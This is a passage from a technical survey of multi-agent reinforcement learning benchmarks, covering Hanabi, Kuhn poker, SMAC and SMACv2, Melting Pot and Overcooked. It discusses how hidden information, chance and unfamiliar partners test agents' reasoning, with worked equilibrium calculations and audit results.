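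Zero-sum tests have a good record too. Resnick and colleagues wanted the field to move on from them, but say that poker and Go competitions led researchers to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations of a game, and counterfactual regret minimization, the basis of most strong poker programs.

Other tests of poker skill have drawbacks. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, note that matches against top professionals are expensive to arrange and take weeks of play before luck averages out. The annual competition between poker programs ended in 2018. Its last winner, Slumbot, remained available as an opponent, but it plans with a simplified version of the game, leaving gaps that opponents can exploit. Another test uses 11,000 hand-picked, solved poker decisions, which don't cover the full range of situations.

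Provost and colleagues instead test every agent against the same opponent, GTO Wizard AI, which approximates an equilibrium. It beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands, whereas a strong professional typically wins about 5. Each player starts every hand with the same number of chips. A statistical correction for luck cuts the standard deviation of the results to about a third, so the test needs about a tenth as many hands. By these standards, a benchmark is bad if its ranking of agents could change with different opponents or a run of good cards.

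But playing against a fixed opponent doesn't measure exploitability, as Provost and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an expected-value mistake, a player makes a move that loses money even against a perfect opponent. In a frequency mistake, a player makes acceptable moves in the wrong proportions. Ann's fondness for rock is a frequency mistake. She averages zero against an opponent who picks all three moves equally often, as a perfect player would, but an opponent who noticed the habit could win 0.25 a game. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never exploits such habits. Provost and colleagues plan to add opponent modelling to detect them, and to support games with more than two players, where an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average.

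Lanctot and colleagues accept that this measure has limits, because an agent's return depends on its co-players. Their library includes cooperative and mixed-motive games as well as zero-sum ones, and for these it offers α-Rank, which ranks a given set of agents by modelling which would replace which others over time, as if they were competing species. Unlike the Elo ratings used in chess, α-Rank can handle agents that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. But it only compares the agents in the set, so its rankings also depend on which agents are included.

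### Unfamiliar players

Poker researchers try to remove the influence of co-players on the score, but Melting Pot and the ad hoc version of Hanabi are designed to test it. Bard and colleagues write that other agents are "often the most complex part of the environment". They may act at random, change over time or know things that others don't, and there is usually little time to observe them. People can still make sense of one another. For example, a driver who comes up behind a line of stopped cars can guess that an unseen pedestrian is crossing the road by asking why the other drivers have stopped.

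From their first game, Hanabi beginners assume that hints have a purpose. Bard and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to do this with teammates it has never met, and that a high score in self-play is of little use if it requires teammates to follow one policy exactly. The Hanabi program SmartBot, for example, draws conclusions about its own cards by assuming that everyone else is using its policy. With other teammates, it can rule out every possible color and number for one of its cards.

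Leibo and colleagues reach the same position by asking how to test generalization, meaning performance in situations outside an agent's training. Image recognition researchers test a program on pictures it has never seen, and labeling new pictures is fairly easy. For reinforcement learning, even one new test world takes about as much work as a new computer game. But when several agents share a world, each is part of the others' environment, so researchers can create a new test by changing only the other players. Leibo's team makes a new bot by rewarding it for chosen events during training, then linking several learned behaviors with simple code. In Clean Up, the game about a polluted river, one such bot cleans only if others are cleaning.

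Leibo and colleagues use self-driving cars to explain what a group of agents should be able to do. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and that share may change daily. So the cars have to cope with many different social situations and with drivers they have never met, including people. They also have to pass what Leibo and colleagues call a universalization test, meaning that their behavior must still work if everyone adopts it. Melting Pot tests this by filling every seat with copies of one agent, so self-play is one of its several checks.

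Melting Pot deliberately keeps its rules familiar by letting agents practice in a world as much as they like before the test, so if they do badly with new players, unfamiliar terrain isn't the explanation. Agapiou and colleagues accept any training method that doesn't use the test players. They warn of "fooling ourselves" by testing agents only with the partners they trained with, because the agents may have adapted to each other's habits. They consider such a test a bad benchmark, however complicated the game.

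The Melting Pot paper also gives a broader reason for giving priority to other players. It argues that human perception, memory and planning are unremarkable for a mammal of our size, and that people are unusual in their social abilities, such as negotiating, building a reputation, teaching and keeping promises. If so, researchers who want human-like AI should test those abilities. The paper justifies its emphasis on mixed motives by comparing them with real life, which is close to the argument for complex games.

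The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the unfamiliar players. Bard and colleagues say the pool must contain diverse strategies, and recommend checking this by pairing its members with one another. They ask for at least 1,000 games with each team because results with a new partner vary. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of agents depends on how much each scenario counts towards the total. The first version of their test also had no scenarios based on language, which seems a larger omission now than in 2021 because many of the agents researchers want to test are language models.

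Bard and colleagues' Hanabi software gives agents, by default, a record of everything past hints have revealed about the cards, because people tend to find remembering the hints a tedious distraction. Researchers who think memory is part of the test would object to this default.

### Properties that agents can't ignore

An agent may be able to win a game while ignoring its hidden cards, dice or unpredictable teammates. Ellis and colleagues therefore propose checking which information agents can do without. If an open-loop policy, which ignores what happens during play, can win, then winning does not show that an agent responds to events. They call a lack of chance a major flaw in a general benchmark because an agent then has to handle only one sequence of events.

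Ellis and colleagues also define when hidden information matters, which they call "meaningful partial observability". One agent must see something relevant to another agent's present or future choices that the other neither knows nor can infer from its own observations. The recipe in OvercookedV2 meets this definition when only one chef can read it. The color of the kitchen walls would not, because it is irrelevant to the task. A recipe that neither chef could find out would not either, because neither could help the other learn it.

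Under this definition, a game needs chance to have this kind of hidden information. If the recipe were always onion soup, the chef who couldn't read it would learn that during training and never need a teammate's help. In any game that always starts and unfolds the same way, an agent can memorize what its teammates would have seen. This is why Ellis and colleagues gave SMACv2 random battles before they added the option that hides enemies.

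Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, a position paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), extend the demand from seeing to remembering and to predicting what teammates will do. They propose two principles for new cooperative benchmarks:

1. Agents should have to base their behavior on what they observe.
2. Agents should have to use memory to reason about the other agents.

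Tessera and colleagues invented the Prediction Game to show how a benchmark can fall short. Four agents each choose an action and guess what the others will choose, and the whole team's reward depends on how many guesses are right. Each agent sees only its two neighbors' previous actions. Agents that learn together can guess correctly without watching the others if they settle on a convention, such as each always choosing the same action, even though the task seems to require a model of the other players. To remove this shortcut, Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the agents with scripted players that cycle through the actions in a fixed order, starting each game at a random point. To predict these players, a learning agent has to watch them and work out where they are in the cycle.

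Many researchers treat such conventions as a defect of the learning algorithm and try to build a better algorithm. Tessera and colleagues instead blame the benchmark, because it gave the agents no reason to do anything harder. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), an audit of 37 scenarios, similarly distinguishes what a benchmark is meant to test from what it requires of the agents.

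This standard is conclusive only when an agent succeeds without the information in question. If a blind agent does well, the task doesn't require sight, but if it fails, the task may still be much easier than its designers think. An agent might need to see the board but not to remember anything or consider its teammates. The evidence also depends on which agents researchers try. Tessera and colleagues used a single learning algorithm, which trains each agent independently, and they call their set of benchmarks a small sample. Ellis and colleagues recommend using several benchmarks wherever possible, because a good one is hard to design and a whole research community can overfit to a popular one.

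### Where the views conflict

The four views are compatible, and some researchers have worked on benchmarks that reflect more than one. Jakob Foerster co-authored the papers that introduced Pommerman, Hanabi as a benchmark, and SMACv2. Marc Lanctot worked on both OpenSpiel and Hanabi, and Alexander Vezhnevets and John Agapiou worked on both StarCraft II and Melting Pot. Hanabi's two versions also serve different aims. The ad hoc version serves the third view, while self-play gives scores that are easy to compare because nobody has to choose outside partners.

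Even so, the views can lead to opposite decisions about the same game. Tessera and colleagues agree with Melting Pot that agents may succeed with familiar partners without any reasoning. But Tessera and colleagues see a convention among agents that trained together as a sign that the game needs changing. Melting Pot treats picking up other players' conventions as a skill worth testing and changes the partners instead, in some scenarios by placing a few agents among a majority that has its own conventions.

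Those who favor complex games and those who want evidence that a game requires the reasoning it is meant to test also disagree about what a designer has to prove. Vinyals and colleagues trust StarCraft II partly because its makers designed it to challenge people. Ellis and colleagues found that SMAC, a benchmark based on StarCraft II, kept less of the game's difficulty than researchers had assumed.

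A changing number of players is less contentious. Of the researchers discussed here, only Qi and colleagues make a case for it, and none of the others argues against it, so the main question is what it adds. On five other questions, the views diverge:

1. **Does hidden information force an agent to reason about it?** Qi and colleagues count the property as present if players can't see the full state, while Ellis and colleagues also want proof that it affects how agents must play.
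2. **Does chance test reasoning or only add noise?** Ellis and colleagues add randomness so that agents can't replay a fixed plan, while Provost and colleagues work to remove the effect of luck from the score.
3. **Can play be scored when there is no single best strategy?** Exploitability has a clear meaning with two players and opposed payoffs, but Resnick and colleagues want researchers to leave that setting.
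4. **Does playing with strangers test more than playing with copies of oneself?** Agapiou and colleagues consider it essential, but the answer may depend on which strangers the researchers choose.
5. **Is it better to use one complex game or many games that vary one property?** A complex game can show whether an agent copes with everything at once, while simpler games make it easier to find out why it fails.

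## Does hidden information force an agent to reason about it?

Hiding a card from a player doesn't guarantee that the player will reason about it, though in theory the player should. A player who can't see everything needs a belief about what is hidden, and should update it whenever another player's move reveals something. When interests conflict, the player should also act at random some of the time, so that opponents can't infer its hidden information from its moves. Kuhn poker is small enough to work through all of this by hand.

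### Bluffing with three cards

Kuhn poker, named after the mathematician Harold Kuhn, is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, which the other can't see. Ann can bet one more chip or check, which means passing. If she bets, Ben can call by matching her chip, or fold and give up the pot. If she checks, Ben can also check, or he can bet, and then Ann has to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

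With the cards face up, the player with the lower card would never risk a second chip, so the higher card would always win exactly one and the game would be even. With hidden cards, the equilibrium policies are:

- **Ann** bets a jack with probability *α*, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3. She bets a king with probability 3*α* and always checks a queen. If Ben bets after she checks, she folds a jack, calls with a king, and calls with a queen with probability 1/3 + *α*.
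- **Ben** always bets or calls with a king. With a queen, he calls one bet in three and checks if Ann checks. With a jack, he folds to a bet, but if Ann checks he bluffs one time in three.

These rates leave the other player with nothing to gain by switching. Suppose Ben has the queen and Ann bets. Before the bet, she was equally likely to have the jack or the king. Since she bets a king three times as often as a jack, Ben should now believe that she is bluffing with probability

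P(jack | bet) = *α* / (*α* + 3*α*) = 1/4

If Ben calls, he wins the three chips in the pot a quarter of the time and loses one more chip the rest of the time, which averages zero, the same as folding. His calling rate likewise makes checking and bluffing equal for Ann when she holds a jack. If she checks, she loses one chip. If she bluffs, Ben has the king half the time and she loses two. The other half of the time he has the queen, and she wins one chip when he folds (two times in three) and loses two when he calls, which averages zero. So bluffing also loses her one chip on average.

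Ann's expected result is easiest to calculate when *α* is 0, which means she always checks. With a jack, she loses one chip. With a queen, calling and folding are worth the same to her, so we can assume she folds. She then loses one chip if Ben has the king. If he has the jack, she wins one chip two times in three and loses one when he bluffs, an average of +1/3. The queen averages −1/3 overall. With a king, she wins one chip if Ben has the queen and an average of 4/3 if he has the jack, because he sometimes bluffs. The king averages 7/6 overall. Her average across the three cards is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18. Ann loses a little on average because Ben sees her move before he makes his.

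In the equilibrium where *α* is 1/3, Ann bets every king and a third of her jacks. Suppose she changes only how often she bluffs with a jack. If she never bluffs, a bet always means a king, so Ben can fold every queen and her kings stop earning the extra chip. If she always bluffs, a bet is as likely to mean a jack as a king, and Ben can call with every queen. The table also includes a player who bets every hand without looking at her card.

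| Ann's policy | Loss per hand if Ben plays his equilibrium policy | Loss per hand if Ben knows her policy and plays the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: bluffs with a third of her jacks | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Never bluffs, but bets every king | 1/18 | 2/18 |
| Always bluffs with a jack | 1/18 | 5/18 |
| Bets every hand without looking | 2/18 | 6/18 |

Never bluffing is a mistake only if the player still bets her kings. A player who checks every card in the first round also never bluffs, but she is playing an equilibrium strategy.

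The middle column matters most for testing. Against an opponent who sticks to the equilibrium, Ann can bluff always or never and lose nothing extra, because a fixed opponent doesn't punish mistakes in how often she bluffs. Even if she ignores her card, she loses only an extra 1/18 of a chip per hand. The result of a hand has a standard deviation of about 1.5 chips, so an examiner would need roughly 3,000 hands before that loss was twice the standard error. Even in Kuhn poker, which is entirely about hidden cards, a short match against a strong opponent who doesn't adapt could fail to show that an agent never uses its own card.

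### The finesse in Hanabi

Hanabi players also draw conclusions from one another's moves, but the player making the move wants those conclusions to be correct. The clearest example is the finesse, a tactic that Bard and colleagues describe experienced players using.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo play in that order. The white stack has its 1, and the red stack is empty. Cleo holds the red 2, which she can't see. Ann uses a hint to tell Cleo that this card is a 2. Cleo will probably assume it is the white 2, which would fit, and play it by mistake. Ben, who moves before Cleo, can see that it is red. He reasons that Ann would sensibly give this hint only if he held the red 1 and she expected him to play it first. He plays his newest card, because players normally assume that such a card is the newest one. It is the red 1, so Cleo can now play her red 2, and both plays result from one hint.

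Ben has to reason about what Cleo will wrongly believe and what Ann expects him to conclude from it. Ann needs him to be predictable. If she sometimes gave the same hint when Ben had no red 1, he would waste one of the team's lives and learn to ignore the signal. In poker, by contrast, she would gain by making her bets ambiguous.

Bard and colleagues point out that in both games, the effect of a move depends on what the player would have done in other situations. Ann's bet with a king earns more because she also bets some jacks, and her hint to Cleo works because she wouldn't give it without a reason. An agent that learns by varying one move at a time can therefore misjudge a signal, because it changes the move but not how the other players interpret that move. A Hanabi team can also get stuck in an equilibrium where players neither send signals nor look for them, because doing either is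 useless without the other.

### Hidden information that only a teammate can supply

A game can hide a lot of information without requiring any of this reasoning. Ellis and colleagues count hidden information as meaningful only if an agent needs it and depends on a teammate for it, and by that standard the original SMAC has very little. Its units see further than they can shoot, and the two armies start close together, so a unit can attack whatever enemy it sees without learning anything from its teammates.

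The extended partial observability challenge, SMACv2's harder option, is meant to change that by hiding each enemy from the teammates of the first agent to spot it. Researchers can give each teammate a probability *p* of seeing the enemy anyway. The game draws the outcome once, and it holds for the whole battle. Ellis and colleagues recommend setting *p* to zero.

Ellis and colleagues had to make two other changes before the hidden enemies mattered much. The game normally gives each agent a list of the attacks it can currently make, and with this list, agents did almost as well at *p* = 0 as at *p* = 1. They removed the list, so an agent that attacks an enemy out of range now wastes its turn. They also gave the agents a sixth unit against five enemies, because in five-against-five battles the agents seemed too busy with the basics for the choice of target to make much difference.

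With these changes, the two learning algorithms tested came close to solving the task in several cases when every agent could see every enemy in range. They struggled to reach even modest win rates when *p* was zero, and giving each teammate a 50% chance of seeing an enemy helped very little.

That gap is good evidence that the hidden enemies matter, but much weaker evidence that the challenge makes agents reason, because the agents mostly failed. Ellis and colleagues think algorithms that learn to pass on information through their actions could narrow the gap. They don't show how well a perfect reasoner would do when only one teammate can see each enemy, so some of the gap may be impossible to close.

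### An audit of 37 scenarios

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* is the broadest attempt so far to check whether cooperative benchmarks elicit reasoning about hidden information. The researchers trained agents in 37 scenarios from popular suites, using two common learning algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO. Both give each agent its own policy, which acts on that agent's own observations, but MAPPO evaluates the agents' progress during training using information from the whole team.

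The auditors trained two versions of each agent, one with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and one that reacted only to its current observation. They repeated each training run with 10 random seeds. They counted memory as helpful if the agents with memory scored significantly higher (*p* < 0.05 in a paired test) and their actions depended on their history. Agents showed some dependence on history in all 37 scenarios, so the scores alone determined whether memory counted as helpful.

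They also measured how agents played, using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One measure captures how much an agent's history adds to its current observation in predicting its next action. Another, called private information flow, captures how much a teammate's history adds to the agent's own:

PIF(*i* → *j*) = I(*h*ᵢ ; *a*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ)

Here *a*ⱼ is agent *j*'s action, *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are everything each agent has seen and done up to that moment, and I is the information that the first item gives about the second when the third is already known. Two further measures test for coordination. One is whether teammates' simultaneous actions are more closely related than their current observations explain, and the other is whether one agent's past helps predict a teammate's next action. To allow for chance, the auditors recomputed each measure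 after shuffling the order of the agents' actions. They counted a property as present if any agent's score, under any training set-up, exceeded the average for the shuffled data.

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory helped | Teammate's history predicted actions | Simultaneous actions linked | Teammate's past influenced actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (small worlds of moving particles) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
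| SMAX, original StarCraft maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (robots with several agents per body) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios. In the rest, agents that reacted only to the present did about as well or better. Only MPE met all four criteria in every scenario, although it is one of the simplest suites in the audit. In its Speaker-Listener game, one agent knows the target but can't move, and the other can move but learns about the target only through a narrow message channel. Memory helped more there than in the other two MPE games, and the speaker's past had the strongest influence on its partner. In Simple Reference, each agent can tell the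 other its target at every step, and the agents made the least use of their history. The agents' behavior depended more on what they could tell each other, and how often, than on how much information was hidden at the start.

Memory helped on all 12 maps of SMAX, a simplified remake of the StarCraft battles in SMAC, but part of the gain may come from better timing rather than from keeping track of enemies out of sight. A network with memory can count time steps, and a policy given only the time step can win many battles in the original SMAC.

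Teammates' information predicted actions in 26 scenarios. The share of Overcooked layouts with this property rose from 20% in V1, where both chefs see everything, to 82% in V2, where they don't. The auditors take this rise as confirmation that the measure works, because it matches what V2's designers intended. For StarCraft, the share was 67% on both the original and the newer maps, so they suggest that the redesign may not have had its intended effect. The newer figure is two maps out of three, and none of the three is the six-against-five challenge that Ellis and colleagues built for this purpose.

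The exact value of PIF is zero in any game where the agents choose their actions separately. Each agent acts on its own history, perhaps with some randomness of its own, so once we know that history, nothing a teammate knows can improve our prediction. In Kuhn poker, if we know that Ben has a queen and that Ann has bet, learning her card doesn't help us predict whether he will call. The positive readings must therefore come from estimating PIF with limited data. The auditors acknowledge that their estimators are biased when data is scarce, and they shuffle the actions to correct for this. But shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own history, so it may leave much of the bias in place.

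The measure in the table's last column doesn't have this problem. It leaves out the agent's current observation, so it can detect the effect of a teammate's last move on what the agent now sees. It also rose from 2 of 5 layouts in the first version of Overcooked to all 11 in V2, so the chefs in V2 probably do respond to each other more. But it detects any influence between teammates, whether or not something is hidden, and memory helped in none of the V2 layouts, including those where a chef has to discover a signal during play.

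### Why memory did not help in Hanabi

Hanabi's result is the most surprising in the audit, because the game is built around drawing inferences from past hints. On its 25-point scale, agents with memory scored a median of only 0.279 points higher than agents without it, and the difference was not significant.

This is most likely because the software stores much of what agents would otherwise have to remember. The version by Bard and colleagues gives agents a record of past hints by default, but it also offers a minimal observation without that record for researchers who want to test memory.

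The audit probably used the version of Hanabi in *JaxMARL*, a software library, because its training settings match that library's. An agent in that version receives 658 numbers each turn, according to *string observation and better flax model* (mttga, 2024), an update to the code and its documentation. Of these, 350 describe what the hints and the visible cards imply about each card in both hands, including the probability that it is a red 2, for example. The agent also sees its partner's latest move, which in a two-player game is the only thing that has happened since its own last turn. In an earlier paper, Tessera and colleagues also found that agents without memory matched those with it in two-player Hanabi, and noted that their agents saw the entire discard pile. They added that memory might be necessary if agents received different observations.

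Players then need memory only to recall why a teammate made an earlier move. For example, a hint about a red card might imply that the card is playable, but the player may not play it for several turns. The list of past hints includes the color but not the implication.

Some agents already average about 24 out of 25, which also leaves little room for improvement. In tests by Bard and colleagues, a program called BAD, which tracks what each move implies about the hidden cards, averaged 23.92 points with two players, against 22.73 for a more conventional learner with memory. They thought this suggested that explicit beliefs are valuable. But *JaxMARL* (2023) reports an average of 23.95 for IPPO, which has no special method for working out what a teammate's moves imply.

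Neither explanation is certain. Training the same agents on the minimal observation would test the explanations directly. If memory then helped, the audit's result would apply to the default settings rather than to Hanabi in general.

### Two algorithms or the game itself?

The audit measures what IPPO and MAPPO learn, which may differ from what the games require. A better algorithm might find a use for memory in Hanabi or Overcooked V2 that these two miss. The auditors acknowledge that stronger or weaker algorithms could give different results for the same scenario. They chose these two because researchers use them widely.

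The objection is strongest where both versions of an agent play badly, because matching scores may then mean only that neither has learned the game. It is weaker where an agent without memory plays almost perfectly, as in two-player Hanabi, because even a better algorithm could gain little from memory, at least with the observations the agent receives.

There is also evidence that IPPO can learn to use memory when a task requires it. In the Prediction Game, Tessera and colleagues found that agents with neither sight nor memory scored about 9, against 9.97 for agents with both. When they replaced two of the four players with scripted ones after training, every type of agent fell below 5. They then trained new agents alongside the scripted players from the start. The agents with memory learned to predict the scripted players, those without memory did worse, and the blind ones failed. The algorithm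 was the same throughout, so the change in the task must explain the difference.

The cooperative game Yōkai offers a similar contrast with Hanabi. Players group cards on a shared surface, track them as the layout changes, and can end the game early if they are confident enough in what they have inferred. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (2025) reports that, among agents without perfect memory, those with a dedicated memory module did best. Even perfect memory wasn't enough for agents to cooperate well, which suggests that they struggle to work out what their partner knows as well as to remember the cards.

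### Asking language models what they believe

Researchers can ask a language model directly what it thinks is hidden. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models in five-player Hanabi, with 30 to 50 games for each. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how the recipient would understand it. The recipient wrote down its own interpretation. Another language model then gave two scores for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. The first-order score measures how well the recipient's interpretation matched the hinter's reason, and the second-order score measures how well the hinter's prediction matched that interpretation.

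Across the models, the game score correlated at 0.76 with the first-order score and at 0.58 with the second-order score. Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's intentions matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will understand yours.

The correlation may simply be because better models do better at both tasks. Some models also depart from the pattern. Llama-3.3-70B had a higher first-order score than Qwen3-30b (82 against 73 out of 100) but a much lower score in the game (7 against 20). Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the judgment of the language model that compares the statements. Even the best player, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 30 out of 100, equivalent to seven or eight cards out of 25, so we can learn little from the results about what good play requires. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier.

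Small poker-like games allow a stricter test, because a solver can compute the right belief at every decision. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo, on Kuhn poker and four other two-player zero-sum games. In every game, each model played 10,000 hands against each of four kinds of opponent. After the model chose each action, a separate prompt asked it how likely each possible hidden state was. The paper compared this stated belief with the one that would be correct against an equilibrium opponent, and checked whether the action was a best reply to the stated belief.

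Some models weren't using the information they could see. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where an equilibrium player would vary its action, the model made the same choice every time it had the same options. In Kuhn poker, OLMo chose the same action whatever its card, while Qwen's choices varied with its card. These results came from temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer. At that setting, a model can't bluff with a third of its jacks, because it answers the same prompt the same way every time.

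The pattern also depended on the prompt and settings, not on the model alone. With a little randomness in the answers, the number of combinations in which the model never varied its action fell from 16 to 5, out of the 46 that Kingston and colleagues could assess. With an earlier version of the prompt, Mistral ignored its card in Kuhn poker and OLMo mostly didn't.

The results about beliefs held up better. Kingston and colleagues measured the distance between two beliefs as the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If Ben has the queen and Ann bets, the correct belief is 1/4 jack and 3/4 king, so a model that ignored the bet and answered 50–50 would be 0.25 away. On average, the three models were between 0.250 and 0.288 away. They did better than giving every possibility equal odds, which was about 0.35 away, but worse than ignoring everything opponents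 did and keeping the belief from the start of the hand, which was between 0.17 and 0.23 away.

The models' actions didn't follow closely from their stated beliefs either. Between 39% and 53% of actions were best replies to the belief the model had just stated, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. When a model's actions did respond to the state of the game, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell 4 points short. The prompts may explain part of the mismatch, since the one about beliefs told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent and the one for actions didn't describe the opponent. Giving the models a record of earlier hands made their actions more varied in most cases, but it made their stated beliefs less accurate.

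Scoring each decision like this reveals mistakes that a win rate can hide, as the table of Ann's losses shows. But the belief scored as correct is right only against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. If the opponent bets every hand, a model would lose marks for rightly concluding that the bets carry no information. Kingston and colleagues make no claims about larger models, but are running a further test on models of about 30 billion parameters, some of them trained to reason at length.

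## Does chance test reasoning or only add noise?

An agent doesn't need its observations if the game unfolds the same way every time. Suppose the start never varies, each combination of moves always has the same effect, and the other players follow fixed rules. Each later state is then *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *a*ₜ is what the agents do at step *t*, so the first state *s*₀ and the list of moves *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on determine everything that happens. Someone could record the moves of the best possible team in one game, and another team could repeat them for the same score. Randomizing can't beat this, because a team that varies its moves never scores higher on average than the best list it might play. So an open-loop policy, which replays such a list, can be optimal no matter how much information the game hides.

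Chess has no dice and always starts from the same position, but nobody can win by repeating a memorized list of moves, because opponents reply differently from game to game. This variation has the same effect as dice. Against a program that always gave the same reply to the same moves, a player could keep winning by repeating the moves of one won game.

Opponents may still vary too little. In Game Arena's chess contest, the language models all favored the same opening, the Sicilian Defense, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second version in which each game started from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking barely changed. The top two models swapped places, but their ratings were almost equal in both versions. The weaker models often proposed illegal moves and had to retry. In the games with the most retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came early. This is consistent with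 a model remembering standard openings and struggling once its opponent's replies lead to an unfamiliar position.

The original SMAC varies neither the start nor the opponent. *StarCraft II*'s built-in program is supposed to control the enemy at a "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight remake of SMAC, tested this by changing the difficulty level in three scenarios. The enemy behaved exactly as before, and agents that moved at random earned the same rewards to at least ten decimal places. After also removing the program from the game, the researchers concluded that it never gives the enemy any orders. Instead, the enemy units follow one instruction in the map file, which tells them to advance on a point, usually where the agents start, and attack.

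*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts SMACv2, which changes how battles start, with SMAC-HARD, which randomly picks the enemy's script from several. The paper's own tests keep the scenario fixed and change how the enemy behaves. An agent might handle one kind of variation but not the other.

### Winning battles without looking

Ellis and colleagues tested the open-loop argument on SMAC in 2022. They used two leading algorithms: MAPPO, which adjusts each agent's policy directly, and QMIX, which estimates the team's future reward by combining an estimate for each agent. They trained a closed-loop version of each algorithm that received the usual observations plus the time step, and an open-loop version that received only the time step and the agent's identity. Both versions could use information about the whole battle during training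 but not during play. Ellis and colleagues tried open-loop QMIX only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

The blind agents did worse overall, but how much worse depended on the map. The map names list the units, so 8m_vs_9m has eight marines against nine.

| How the open-loop agents did | Maps |
|---|---|
| As well as agents that could see, with MAPPO | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
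| Clearly worse than agents that could see, but still won often | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| Learned nothing with MAPPO, but did well with QMIX | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Found no good policy with either algorithm | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor |

The blind agents failed completely only on the four maps in the last row. Even those failures don't prove that agents need to see the battle to win. On 2c_vs_64zg, blind agents failed with one algorithm and succeeded with the other, so a failure may just mean that the algorithm didn't find a winning list of actions. SMAC's battles involve very little chance, so winning lists may exist for the last four maps too. In corridor, for example, six units have to block a narrow passage against 24, a tactic that is hard to discover by trial and error whether or not the agents can see.

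In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues examined what QMIX had learned. They took agents that could see and trained another network to predict the agents' estimates of the team's future reward from incomplete information. When this network received only the time step, its typical error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle, and about 15% at worst. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment. A team that wins nearly every battle collects its rewards on a fairly regular schedule, so the time step may predict its future reward well even if its agents must watch the enemy to decide whom to shoot.

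SMACv2 replaces the fixed start with a random one. It draws each unit's type at random from three possibilities. It either scatters the agents on one side of the map and places the enemy as their mirror image, or puts the agents in the center with enemies along the four diagonals. When the two sides are equal in number, they also have the same types of unit, so neither gets a better army by luck.

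On SMACv2, an open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any map, including those where agents that could see won often. In the prediction experiment, hiding everything raised the error by at most 0.07 of the average estimate on the old maps, but by at least 0.12 on the new five-unit maps. After 10 million steps of training, the agents that could see won roughly half their games when the sides were equal, but very few when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23.

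Those battles were still hard in 2026. *MAGIC* (2026), which compares six algorithms, gives these win rates:

| Algorithm | 3s5z (old map, blind agents matched sighted ones) | Corridor (old map, blind agents failed) | Protoss, five against five (SMACv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92% | 48% | 37% |
| MAPPO | 94% | 55% | 48% |
| The paper's new algorithm | 98% | 83% | 67% |

The first map is nearly useless for comparing algorithms, since all six won between 89% and 98% of battles. But corridor, which has a fixed start, separates them about as well as the random battles do. So a benchmark can be hard without random starts, though random starts do guard against one specific shortcut.

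*MASTARS* (2026) reports that QMIX agents trained on SMACv2 fell well short of winning every battle, and attributes this to SMACv2's greater randomness and difficulty. This shortfall is hard to interpret because some random battles may be unwinnable, especially for an outnumbered team. Comparisons between algorithms can also depend on the score used. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a new algorithm earned slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as many battles.

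Researchers met the same problem earlier in single-player Atari games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a program that earned top scores by memorizing sequences of moves and ignoring the screen. It proposes "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the player's last move instead of making the one just chosen. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered scores but did not change which of two algorithms scored higher.

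### When chance is only noise

An agent has to check the result of a chance event only if the event comes before one of its decisions and affects which move is best. In the stone game with slips, Ann may have to check the pile before her second move. Suppose instead that moves never slip, but after the last stone a lottery swaps the winner and loser one time in four. Ann's right opening now wins 75% of games instead of all of them, and her wrong one wins 25% instead of none. She has nothing new to observe or work out, so the lottery only makes her skill harder to measure.

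SMACv2's random starts are useful because the agents can see their own units before they fight. In poker, the cards on the table change how a player should bet, but once both players have bet all their chips, the cards still to come only add luck. *STORI* (2025) lets researchers control different kinds of randomness separately in versions of single-player Atari games. This would help show which kinds an agent can handle.

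Even useful chance makes a test more expensive. If the result of one game has a standard deviation of *σ*, the number of games needed to measure an average result to within *δ*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* ≈ (1.96 *σ* / *δ*)²

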